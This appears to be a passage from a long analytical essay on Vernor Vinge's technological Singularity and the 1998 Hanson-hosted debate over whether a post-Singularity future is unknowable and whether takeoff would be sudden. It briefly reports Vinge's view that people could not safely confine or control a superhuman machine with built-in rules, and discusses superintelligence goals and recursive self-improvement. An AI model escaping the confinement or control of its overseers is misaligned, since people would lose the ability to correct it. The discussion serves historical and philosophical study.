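Vinge thought that *intelligence amplification*, the use of technology to improve people's abilities, was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than the AI projects most people had in mind. Evolution, he argued, had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so engineers who started from a working mind wouldn't have to understand it first and then rebuild it. The work was also going on without any special programme, because every improvement in finding and sharing information added a little to natural intelligence. He claimed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

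That example is less impressive than it sounds, because full marks may show only that the tests are too easy for someone with a computer, as an arithmetic test is for someone with a calculator. The general argument is better, but it assumes that the human mind will accept large additions, and Vinge's own figures suggest how difficult that would be. A direct link into the brain carrying 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus, and it might not need precise placement. A connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would require a web of electrodes placed with great precision and a detailed knowledge of how vision is organised. Vinge thought the problem would be vastly harder if the new channel had to be added to sight instead of replacing it. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose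 brains might grow around the connection.

His other proposals needed no surgery. He wanted tournaments to admit teams of humans and chess programs, designers to let people use computers away from their desks, and researchers to treat a group of people on a local network as a single combined organism. The internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it might bring about the Singularity first.

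Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, since people would take part in the change themselves. By the end of the essay he was no longer sure. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and human minds were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, while a machine built from scratch might not have that inheritance. In his 2005 talk he credited this objection to his friend Mike Gannis, who had added that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge proposed spreading the benefits as widely as possible and encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research. Large numbers of enhanced people might at least be able to follow events as they sped up.

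### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993. He argued that the work would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that outlawed an advance would only ensure that someone else made it first. He also doubted that people could safely confine a superhuman machine or control it with built-in rules.

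In this part of the essay, Vinge argues from incentives and doesn't need an analogy. The argument explains well why a country or company would be reluctant to stop alone. It is less convincing about an agreement among all of them, because governments "in deadly fear" would have a strong reason to watch each other and enforce a ban. Vinge needed the further premise that they couldn't detect or punish cheating. He may have thought this obvious for research that needs only computers and programmers, but he didn't argue for it. His argument also covers only steps that benefit whoever takes them. A final step that everyone expected to be fatal would not, although rivals might disagree about which step that was.

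Vinge thought people could still have some influence over the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche: a small nudge can start one, and whoever starts it has some freedom to choose where. But people might not know which nudge was right. He said the outcome could be "pretty bad" and named human extinction as one possibility. He thought there might be worse, such as minds of roughly human ability that more capable minds kept for dull, specialised work.

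### The signs of approach

Vinge expected to see symptoms before the singularity, starting with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs. A smaller and more elite part of humanity would do the truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. Other creative people would begin to share the science fiction writers' difficulty. He had already heard comic book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

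Vinge expected ideas to spread faster, with even radical ones soon becoming commonplace. When he started writing, he recalled, it was easy to think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He conceded that he might be losing his imagination with age. He thought the Singularity would become a familiar notion, but its arrival could still be a great surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. For some time before the Singularity arrived, he predicted, critics of machine intelligence would continue to get good press.

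In 1998 Vinge wrote that trends in software could also indicate whether a Singularity was coming. If programmers went on designing large systems line by line, as engineers do, he would bet against it. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, a Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in terms of animals.

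### How it might not happen

From the start, Vinge took seriously the idea that the Singularity might never happen. His 1993 essay mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against the possibility of machine minds. If either was right, or if neurons were far more capable than most people thought, there might be no Singularity. In that case, he expected hardware to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computers would be very powerful and excellent at signal processing, but they would never develop minds.

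The levelling off is essential to this story. If hardware had kept doubling every 18 months, even the most pessimistic estimate of the brain's power would only have postponed parity to the 2040s. By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection anyway. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still not know how to organise it. He had put this in 1998 as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the two familiar rules that whatever can go wrong will, and that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The maximum effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

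E = c ln H

Here c is a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same fixed amount to E, so exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in software. To double E, engineers have to square H. If H goes from a thousand to a million, E doubles, and for E to double again, H has to reach a trillion. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, and he admitted he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

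Even if it were true, the rule would not be enough to stop acceleration. Solomonoff had assumed that the percentage rate at which hardware improves is proportional to the size of the research community. Put software effectiveness in the place of the researchers, and the equation becomes

dH/dt = kH ln H

where k is another constant. Hardware would then follow the double exponential curve, and something else would have to hold it back.

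In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told a conference of computing professionals not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", although he had dated the Singularity largely by extrapolating one. He recommended preparing several scenarios and watching for signs of each. Exponential growth in hardware might continue long enough to produce superhuman successors. It might level off, leaving programmers to dig through old software forever. Or it might collapse, because civilisation relied on semiconductors in nearly everything and a single kind of failure could disable them all.

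Vinge described the levelling off most fully in a lecture for the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), where he called it the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, ever larger software projects fail, some so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down although no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research then suffers for lack of better computers, and strong AI never arrives. Vinge imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity is.

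Vinge then described three scenarios that could follow from that point. In "A Return to MADness", nuclear powers go back to threatening each other with mutual destruction, and one day they carry out the threat. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, settling at about 3 billion according to the Long Now Foundation's summary, while education and longer lives make people wiser. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries repeat over a long period, and the most useful people are archaeologists and those who can salvage old software. Vinge thought the third scenario much more plausible than the second.

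Vinge said at the start of the lecture that a Singularity was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, which left open how likely a catastrophe was. He granted that planning for the centuries after a Singularity would be almost impossible by definition, but the alternatives gave long-term planners something to work on. His main recommendation was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, starting with a way to reach orbit at a tenth of the current cost or less. These would protect the species from a disaster on one planet, and separate settlements could compare their histories over the centuries to learn which risks were deadly.

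## The 1998 exchange on whether the future would be unknowable

The closest examination of Vinge's claim that nobody could see past the Singularity was a discussion Robin Hanson organised in September 1998. Vinge noted that in earlier conversations, most critics had doubted that anyone could build a machine with human abilities. Hanson's commenters largely accepted that this was possible, and objected most often to the idea that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

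Part of the reason is who replied. None of the eminent outsiders Hanson had invited, including Gunther Stent, sent a comment. The thirteen people who did were mostly futurists and novelists who already took superhuman intelligence seriously, so they could go straight to discussing what it would be like. The comments had to be short (Yudkowsky's limit was 1,500 words), but Yudkowsky (1998) then answered the others at much greater length in *Singularity Analysis* and defended unknowability more fully than Vinge did.

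### Three senses and three claims

Anders Sandberg had already tried to sort out what people meant by "singularity". Damien Broderick, an Australian writer with a book on the subject, quoted Sandberg's list in a comment. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprints it with seven others. *Transcension* is the moment when people become completely different and unknowable by enhancing themselves or moving their minds into computers. The *inflexion point* is the moment of fastest progress on an S-curve. The *wall*, or prediction horizon, is the date after which events are too strange for people to predict or understand much. Broderick thought that transcension and the wall looked alike only because of our ignorance. Forecasters can know nothing about what lies behind a wall, whereas some versions of transcension have superhuman minds rewriting the laws of physics.

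Bostrom separated three claims instead:

- *Verticality*: at some point, technology develops extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*: beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition of the Singularity. If superhuman machines arrived and technology raced ahead, but somebody had correctly forecast the result, it was unclear whether the Singularity had failed to happen or had happened predictably. Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, but one worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand each other's arguments. Vinge replied that Verticality was just a plausible side effect of Superintelligence.

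Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable, even if the other two claims were true. He pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim, because it means people know very little about the world after the Singularity and also have no way of finding out more.

### Predicting a mind from what it wants

Bostrom's main argument was that people will build the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. With advanced technology, a superintelligence could make the world largely match its values. Anyone who knew those values could therefore predict roughly where the world was heading, just as knowing Deep Blue's goal is enough to predict the outcome of a game. Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis*. Each value that influential people might plausibly hold at the time defines a track. Once history is on a track, it follows it to the end,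 a state of the world that contains as much of the chosen value as possible.

The hypothesis gives forecasters a list of possible futures but not a prediction of which one will happen. If two assumptions hold, that list would still address the worry that people can't even imagine the possibilities.

The first assumption is that builders can give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom admitted that they might fail, but said this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made", and the rest of his argument assumes that nobody makes one. Serious mistakes are common in new technology. If they can happen here, the list of possible goals has to include those that nobody chose, which far outnumber the goals that influential people might want.

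The second assumption is that a superintelligence keeps the values it starts with. Bostrom argued that intelligence alone gives a being no reason to abandon its most fundamental goals. The tendency to rebel in favour of a worthier purpose is at most a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence could aim to turn the universe into park benches, although it's hard to imagine why anybody would build one with that goal.

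Yudkowsky took the opposite view in 1998. He thought that moral questions have true answers, and that a mind able to rewrite itself would drop arbitrary goals as it found them inconsistent. He gave an 85% chance that, for AIs humans could design, there was some level of intelligence beyond which reasoned goals were certain to override arbitrary ones. He had no idea what those reasoned goals would be. If he was right, nobody could predict the outcome from the builders' values. Yudkowsky later gave up this position and agreed with Bostrom that a very intelligent machine could keep an arbitrary goal.

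Some of Bostrom's forecasts needed less knowledge of values. If several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. He also expected, with "a reasonable degree of confidence", that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that people see no alien civilisations because advanced ones are too weird to interact with, but Bostrom thought an expanding civilisation would be hard to miss.

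*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), which urged philosophers to take up forecasting, gives the background to this forecast. A civilisation with self-copying space probes could expand at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light using few resources. At that speed it would cross our galaxy, about 100,000 light years wide, in about a million years. The galaxy has some ten billion habitable planets by the estimate Bostrom used, yet nobody has seen such an expansion. He listed the steps that lead from simple life to a visible wave of colonisation, including the assumption that a civilisation able to expand has a significant probability of choosing to. He called these steps "problematic", and said that at least one would almost certainly have to be false if life had arisen independently on Mars. The paper therefore left open whether a civilisation would choose to expand, which his comment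 treated as fairly safe to assume. The lack of any visible expansion doesn't refute the forecast, since life may be rare, but it means there is no known example of the forecast coming true.

Bostrom conceded that people might know a superintelligence's values and still be ignorant of a great deal. It might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and nobody could say what living in it would feel like. He agreed that posthumans could, in that sense, be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But someone who can't imagine another creature's experience may still be able to predict much of its behaviour.

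### Limits that hold for any mind

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, began with what it means to predict something. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information gave Clinton very good odds. A future is completely unpredictable only if people have no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another. Nielsen found it ridiculous to think this would be true after machines became dominant. He thought people could at least rule some things out.

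Relativity, for example, almost certainly rules out faster-than-light signals, because they would let people send messages into the past. Other limits can go unnoticed for decades after the relevant theory is complete. In 1982 two groups of physicists noticed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proofs used only elementary quantum mechanics from the 1920s, so somebody could have found it half a century earlier. Nielsen concluded that known theories probably contain many more limits on what a superhuman machine could do, and that people could work them out in advance.

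Mathematics also sets limits. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A few pages can describe a circuit with more components than the observable universe has atoms. Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved that no computer, not even a quantum computer, can solve this problem efficiently. He slightly overstated the result. The proof covers conventional computers, and in 1998 specialists believed the same was true of quantum computers but had not proved it.

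These examples convinced Vinge that some clear goals are unattainable. He had once suggested, possibly through a character in a story, that after the Singularity people might attain any goal they could state and objectively measure.

The concession did not weaken his position, because Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability already makes an exception for whatever follows from physics, and the disagreement was about everything else. The speed of light limits how quickly a message can arrive, but it doesn't help predict who will send one or why. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, given how badly forecasters do with existing ones. Sandberg later similarly remarked that experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without singularities. A fair test of Vinge's claim would therefore compare uncertainty about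 what lies beyond the Singularity with the ordinary uncertainty about the world fifty years ahead, which is already great.

Nielsen's second argument did not depend on limits. Very intelligent beings may not want to dominate everything people care about. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and humans and bacteria can each claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly want different things. If superhuman machines occupied a niche of their own, human life outside it would stay about as predictable as before. Vinge found the comparison with bacteria especially interesting and agreed that humans and superhuman machines might coexist. But he warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in places where humans lived.

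### Goldfish, dogs and insects

Vinge relied heavily on comparisons with animals, which Hanson reduced to the claim that people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson objected that the comparison ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that none can understand minds more than a step or two above it. Research on language, logic and computing instead suggests a threshold, above which systems are general enough to express almost any claim and below which they can handle only a few kinds. Humans crossed this threshold when they acquired general language. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't understand anything in the abstract, so it would do no better with a creature only slightly cleverer than itself.

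Hanson thought that, above the threshold, how well one mind can understand another depends mostly on how much it knows about minds in general. People had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. If the most successful new minds could be described only with new concepts, he saw little reason to expect that explaining those concepts to humans would be impossible. Groups also understand and run systems too complicated for any of their members. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a sharp horizon.

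Damien Sullivan, another commenter, based a stronger claim on the theory of computing. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. A patient person with pencil and paper can do the same. Sullivan inferred that the difference between a superhuman mind and a human one would be like that between a fast computer with plenty of memory and a slow one with little, not like that between a computer and a wristwatch. All undamaged humans and other thinking beings could then understand the same things, given enough time and information. Even a mind born with an instinctive grasp of our most advanced theorems would have only a head start on ideas that humans could also reach.

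Yudkowsky replied that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. He asked readers to imagine a process whose output could be produced only by a machine with at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states. A person with unlimited paper could follow it one step at a time. But the brain has only about 10¹⁴ connections, ten thousand times fewer, so no one could hold the whole process in mind or notice what it was doing overall. Similarly, a trained dog might push a computer's symbols around in the right order without learning anything about the program. Yudkowsky called this limit the *complexity barrier*, and suspected that even quite short programs could be too dense for people to grasp.

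This reply is enough to defeat Sullivan's argument, because being able to simulate a mind doesn't imply being able to understand it. It is a weaker objection to forecasting. Nobody can follow all of the more than 10²⁵ molecules in a cubic metre of air, but anyone with a pressure gauge can predict how the pressure will change when the air is heated in a sealed tank. Superhuman minds may or may not have simple large-scale behaviour of this kind. Yudkowsky said he might even bet that they do, at least in the behaviour people could observe.

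Hanson's argument has another kind of gap. Even if superhuman minds could explain themselves to people, Vinge's wall could remain, because it was an obstacle to foresight. Understanding a thing after someone explains it is much easier than foreseeing it. A well-taught scholar from the fourteenth century could probably have learned to understand a telephone network, but no scholar of that time predicted one. Nielsen had warned that "understanding does not necessarily imply predictability".

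Hal Finney (1998), a programmer and a regular on the Extropians' list, accepted the comparison with lower animals. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it means little to say that they don't understand us. But they do have a working model of the world, built into their instincts. He argued that the right question is whether that model also works on humans, at the level of detail the insect needs, and often it does. A butterfly that avoids large animals also avoids people, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well around humans. People might likewise draw a few simple and correct conclusions about minds far beyond them.

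Finney's argument is a good answer to anyone who says nothing can be predicted, but his examples are less reassuring than they seem. Lice and cockroaches prospered, but other insects did not. A butterfly's instincts help it dodge a hand or a net, because a person with a net behaves like other large animals, but they are useless against a farmer who ploughs up the meadow where its caterpillars feed. An insect's model of humans works where they resemble something its ancestors met, and fails for what is new about them, which has often mattered more. Insects also had a great many generations to adjust.

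The goldfish comparison does not accurately describe what humans lack. People can reason abstractly and learn from explanations, and they would design the minds they were trying to predict, whereas goldfish had no part in making humans. But the comparison is still useful as a warning. Before language evolved, no animal could have noticed that it was missing, and people may be just as unaware of another threshold above the human one, if there is one. Hanson's reasons for thinking that general language was the last important step all come from minds that have taken only that step. Sullivan saw this difficulty and added a corollary to his thesis, that he might never know if he was wrong.

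### Minds that merge and split

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that depended on a particular picture of superhuman minds, drawn from large computer networks. He attached a 1996 essay to show what he meant.

The essay compares future minds with bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria exchange genes across a very wide range of types, so even the losers in a competition can contribute to later solutions. Vinge likened them to a library holding four billion years of answers. Corporations also compete largely through knowledge, and what a failed company knew often survives elsewhere. They can merge, grow and break up. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which would form a very large mind to work on a hard problem and later divide into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size. He offered this, with a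 smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

If minds merged and split whenever it was convenient, there might be no stable answer to who wants what. This is a particular problem for Bostrom, because the track hypothesis predicts the future from what a superintelligence wants, and economic forecasts start from separate agents with their own interests. Both methods assume that an agent lasts long enough to have interests.

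Yudkowsky generalised the point into what he called the *simplicity barrier*. People picture the future by changing a few details of the present. A programmer with a much better idea deletes pages of old code and starts again, and Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would treat the world the same way. Most of what people take for granted ultimately rests on evolution, the everyday behaviour of physical objects, or competition between individuals for limited resources, and he expected none of these to survive. A valid argument about life after the Singularity would have to convince a mind that started with no human assumptions.

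This is useful advice for checking a forecast, but it is weaker as an argument for unknowability, because Yudkowsky had to predict a good deal to make it. He claimed to know that superintelligences would find ordinary matter wasteful and rebuild it for computing, which is as specific as anything in Bostrom's comment.

Sullivan instead answered that Vinge's picture described the present. His list post, headed "been there, done that", observed that companies in Silicon Valley already formed, dissolved and recombined in this way, and that a huge structure had come together to send people to the Moon and then broken up. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747. A chief executive's decisions draw on far more thinking than one person could do. If human beings dissolved into a "soup of thinking abilities", no novelist could write about it, yet an economist might observe only a modest rise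 in national income. Whether the future is knowable would then depend on which feature of it someone wanted to know.

Vinge had himself been moving towards a milder view over the previous five or ten years. He had come to think the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's. Most human thought is unconscious, and a superhuman's might be too, but with extraordinarily good intuition because its unconscious parts would be sorting vast amounts of information. He called such a creature "fairly imaginable".

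Vinge was still drawn to the strong claim that the future would be unknowable, but he defended a weaker one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The weaker claim is much harder to argue against, and few of the commenters' arguments apply to it. Hanson had already allowed that new kinds of mind might "somewhat thicken" the fog obscuring the future. The two men still disagreed about how much harder the future would be to understand, and neither had a way to measure that.

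### Horizon or singularity

Alexander Chislenko wanted to replace the word "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer, can be reached from many directions, and moves away as one approaches. He thought that for most people the Singularity had already arrived, since they had no useful model of how their civilisation was changing. He expected a future with more and smarter machines to confuse them about as much as the present did.

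A simple kind of prediction horizon behaves in just this way. Sandberg described economic models in which a small uncertainty about today's prices grows exponentially. If the initial error is ε₀, it grows at a rate λ, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, then the forecast lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1%, the error doubles every year, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100%. The horizon is then about ten years away, and measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it only to about twenty. The horizon moves forward with the forecaster, so someone who waits five years can see five years further, and no particular date is special. If change accelerates, the error's growth rate, λ, rises and the horizon draws closer. People near the Singularity could still forecast, though perhaps only months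 ahead.

Lorrey, another member of the list, countered that people whose intelligence was enhanced as change sped up would also be able to see further ahead, and would still think of themselves as ordinary humans. On his account, the Singularity would always remain in the future.

Vinge replied on 19 September. He agreed that "horizon" was the better word for a person who became superhuman, and he liked its suggestion that change continues. But he had two reasons for keeping "singularity". First, people had crossed technological horizons before, using the ordinary flexibility of the human mind, and he thought the coming change was probably closer in size to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, he objected that a horizon implies a traveller who is the same person on both sides. A human child is in a sense just an enhanced four-cell embryo, but hardly anyone would say that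 the embryo had crossed a horizon. If minds could merge and divide freely, it would be equally odd to say that "we" had moved on to better things.

The second reason is better, and it shifts the argument from knowledge to identity. Chislenko had anticipated it. He accepted that improvement beyond recognition looks much like destruction, and called it "death forward". His remedy was to give up the idea of a fixed self and think of oneself as a process. For a person who can do that, the horizon moves as the process continues, while anyone who can't will reach a point after which they no longer exist to see what follows. Neither man could settle this by forecasting, because it depends on what a person counts as survival.

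### Whether unknowability stops inquiry

Several commenters objected to the claim of unknowability mainly because it ended conversations. Sandberg thought transcension was the most dangerous of his three senses of the Singularity because it was so overwhelming. He complained that it made people feel helpless and that many discussions ended with the remark that nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Hanson said that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many capable people, and that Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would follow the Singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

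Bostrom added that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well. That is an unwelcome practical consequence of believing in Unpredictability, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. The argument also applies fully only to total ignorance. People can try to improve the outcome if they have some reason to think that one choice is likelier to end well than another, and they could have such a reason if the future were only "qualitatively less understandable". Even someone who could see nothing beyond the Singularity might reasonably try to delay it if they liked the present world. But Bostrom's criticism of the strong claim is sound. Vinge had recommended in 1993 that people spread the benefits of enhancement widely, which makes sense only if they can foresee something of what follows.

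Vinge accepted the practical point without rebuking his admirers. He said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death."

Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, suggested collecting every scenario, with or without a Singularity, finding the assumptions on which they differ, and turning each assumption into a question. The questions become the axes of a table, and every empty cell is a scenario that nobody has thought through. Even Yudkowsky's account of the unknowable fits into such a table. He thought the fate of humanity depended on whether superintelligences needed our atoms, whether they valued humans, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade people by force. The possible answers make six combinations. Yudkowsky described what would happen in most of them, and said he saw excellent arguments for every answer,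 which changed monthly. His uncertainty was deep, but it was the kind that Hanson meant by fog.

On 16 September Vinge restated his position to the list and added that this position did not specify the form of the post-human environment. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had organised the discussion believing that Vinge had a definite concept and an analysis to support it, but he now thought that "singularity" meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge's more dramatic opinions, about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast the changes would follow, turned out not to be part of the concept.

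## The 1998 exchange on whether the change would be sudden

After Vinge softened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable", Hanson had little objection to that part of the Singularity idea. On 7 September 1998 he told the Extropians' list that the central issue was now timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might build superhuman minds and a world we can hardly envision if they had a billion years. But Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades, and a comparable transformation within a few years of their arrival.

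Vinge argued that change would be fast by comparing computer simulation with human imagination and natural selection, without giving a rate for what would follow. Yudkowsky had already used arithmetic to make a stronger case for sudden change.

### Machines that double their own speed

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message to the list on 18 November, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". The essay opens with a loose form of Moore's law, that computing speed doubles every two years. Human engineers produce these doublings, and human brains don't get any faster. Suppose that computers take over the engineering once they match humans, and that a doubling still takes two years of work. After two years the machines think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer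 S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the opening lines, which follow the series down to a month and a half and then simply give the word "Singularity". The times have a finite sum:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

So computing speed becomes infinite four years after machines match human engineers. This growth is hyperbolic and comes from the same feedback loop as in Solomonoff's model.

Yudkowsky's argument gave different dates for different inputs. A list message of November 1996 headed *Nanotechnology* put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second, current computers at 10¹², and the doubling time at 18 months. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes nearly 17 doublings, or about 25 years. The series then takes another three years, so the message dated the Singularity to about 2025. The version Papworth copied gave 2021. In the version Hanson quoted in 1998, machines only reached human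 level around 2035.

The change in this example is just as sudden if the machines' speed has a limit instead of becoming infinite. In January 1997, Porter (1997) worked through the series in *COMP/MISC* with a ceiling of a million times human speed. A million is about 2²⁰, so the machines need twenty doublings, which is forty years of work by their own clock. By Yudkowsky's count, that takes four calendar years less two minutes. (Porter got two years, because he started the series with a doubling of one year.) A day before the end, the machines are only about 1,500 times faster than people, and the last doubling takes two minutes.

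Hanson had attacked the example before the essay came out. He pointed out in 1996 that everything depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. If it grows quickly enough, smarter beings will take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the doubling argument would outrun any task, however its difficulty increased. That is a mistake, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose each doubling needs m times as much work as the one before. The machines are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the last, and the total is

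2 + 2(m/2) + 2(m/2)² + … = 4/(2 − m) years, for m below 2

If m is 1, the total is Yudkowsky's four years, and if m is 1.5, it is eight. If m is 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is an ordinary exponential. If m is greater than 2, progress slows. Yudkowsky's premise that speed doubles every two *subjective* years sets m to 1, which assumes the answer to Hanson's question. Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the premise needed a more detailed argument.

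William Kitchen, another member of the list, disagreed with the first point because he thought faster machines would be enough once they could do everything a human engineer does. But he also rejected the premise that a constant amount of brainpower had produced the familiar doubling time. Computers were already helping to design computers, through circuit layout tools, simulators and compilers, and the number of designers had grown considerably. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce another steady doubling time, possibly a shorter one. His criticism was right, but his forecast also depends on a coincidence, because a steady doubling time requires each improvement to be exactly twice as hard as the last.

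On 18 September 1998, Hanson quoted the passage to the list as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that the scenario wasn't plausible. He saw no reason why the doublings should continue forever, or why AIs should have exactly the same abilities as human engineers. He still called the scenario pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

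This was partly a retreat. He had used the doubling argument seriously against Hanson in 1996. A few weeks later, in December, Damien Sullivan, writing under a pen name, warned him that the readers most worth attracting would see through it, and he called it an "attention-catcher". In 1998 he kept only the general point that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. This is true of any positive feedback, including compound interest, which produces ordinary exponential growth and no jump.

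Yudkowsky also argued that fast minds could live through a billion subjective years quite soon, so people who accepted an unrecognisable world in a billion years were objecting only to a speed that made them uncomfortable. At Porter's ceiling of a million times human speed, though, a billion subjective years would take a thousand calendar years. Yudkowsky was also confident because of what he thought he could do himself. Given hardware equal to one brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years, with the Singularity following between an hour and a year later. He has since described everything he wrote up to 2002 as "completely obsolete". In a later paper, announced in *New report*, he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue, which is close to what Hanson had asked him about in 1996.

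### Why Hanson expected steady growth

In his 1998 comment, Hanson described the picture he thought many people had in mind. An engineer works on making itself 1% smarter. Each success makes it more productive, while adding another 1% stays equally hard, so its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students get smarter as they learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more and more slowly. Average intelligence test scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because, in Hanson's words, "their design tasks got harder".

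Only the last example contains the loop Yudkowsky was describing. Students don't redesign their own brains, and people with higher test scores were not working on a way to raise the next generation's scores. But better computers do help engineers make better computers, yet Moore's law had not accelerated.

Even here the loop was incomplete, because computers had improved the engineers' tools but not the engineers themselves. Yudkowsky later used this distinction in a post called *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he guessed that a large change in the speed of the computers used at the chipmaker Intel would shift the doubling time by only about a month, because computing power was not what limited the engineers. If their own thinking was the limit, machines that could do that thinking would have a much larger effect than faster tools.

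Hanson next objected on economic grounds that he knew of little evidence for any simple link between an economy's growth rate and how clever or fast its workers are. If everyone suddenly does calculations in half the time, some kinds of production get cheaper and output jumps once. Suppose the jump doubles the output of an economy that grows at 3% a year. The economy then stays about 23 years ahead of where it would have been, but it still grows at 3%.

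This describes faster accountants well, but it is less clearly true of faster researchers. New ideas are part of what makes an economy grow, and researchers who think faster may produce them at a higher rate for as long as good ones remain. Yudkowsky's loop also consists of many one-time gains, each arriving sooner than the last. To argue that the loop would stall, Hanson had to rely on his first objection, that successive gains get harder.

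He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy got larger. But in that case it had been speeding up for millennia, and he saw no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend, which he later analysed as a series of growth modes.

Hanson also tested Vinge's comparison with natural selection, which he took to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He found two facts that didn't fit. Progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

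Hal Finney answered that other causes could explain the first fact, and that the second might be a matter of quantity, since computers still did only a small part of the world's thinking. If they could use problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times humanity's, problem-solving might grow in proportion. Hanson replied that the economy would then double about every two years, as computing power does, and that he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. Such growth would not be a hard takeoff, but it would be extraordinary, since the economy would grow 32-fold in a decade.

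Finney's threshold better explains the second fact. When a tool speeds up only part of a job, the slow part still limits how fast the job gets done, and for most of the century people did the slow part. So fast computers did little for growth, but this is weak evidence about how machines that can do the whole job would affect it.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

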